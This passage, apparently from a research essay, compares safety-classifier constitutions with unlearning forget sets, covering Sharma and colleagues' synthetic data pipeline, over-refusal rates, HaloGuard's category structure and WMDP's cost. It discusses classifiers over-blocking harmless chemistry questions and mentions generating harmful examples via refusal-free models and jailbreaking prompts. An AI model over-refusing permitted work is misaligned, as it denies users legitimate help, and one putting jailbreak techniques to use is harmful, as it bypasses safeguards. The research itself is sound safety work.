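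A language model then writes requests that span the listed categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Because an ordinary chat model may avoid writing harmful material, Sharma and colleagues use a model that has not been trained to refuse, and another model removes any remaining refusals. BiForget addresses the same problem with jailbreaking prompts. Sharma and colleagues also translate and paraphrase the examples, and add harmless requests collected from contractors.

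The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content. Sharma and colleagues found it essential for keeping the classifiers from blocking too much. The permitted list makes the model write harmless examples close to the boundary, much as a good retain set contains knowledge close to the target. A developer who supplies only the word "biosecurity" gives the model no such list.

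An early version of the classifiers refused far too many requests. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and some of those extra refusals may have been correct. That figure is an average, so the increase could have been much larger for a small group of users.

Suppose one request in a hundred is a harmless graduate-level chemistry question, and a classifier wrongly blocks a quarter of them. That adds only 0.25 points to the overall refusal rate, although a professional chemist would find the model much less useful. An overall average can hide the losses from a forget set in the same way, and those losses would be harder to reverse, because unlearning changes the model's weights, whereas a developer can loosen or retrain a separate classifier.

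A later classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), takes the same approach much further. Its constitution has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The files on harmful subjects list both harmful cases and harmless ones near the boundary, and another 17 files contain only harmless material. Each subject also has one of four risk levels, which explicitly sets how wide the harmless side should be, a choice that a pipeline working from a single keyword leaves to chance. But there are exactly six times as many subcategories as categories, which suggests that at least part of the structure follows a template rather than the natural divisions of each subject.

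Written rules still leave the model much to interpret. When it writes the examples, it has to decide where a question about a standard purification technique falls between high-school chemistry and the purification of restricted chemicals. Rules are also cheaper to write than a benchmark like WMDP, which cost $200,000, but only for people who already know which dangers concern them. Much of WMDP's cost was for experts' time, and writing a good list of rules for biosecurity would take someone with similar knowledge.

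Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment for unlearning, which is to have the same model write one forget set from a list like this and another from the concept's name alone, then ask the people who wrote the list to label both sets.
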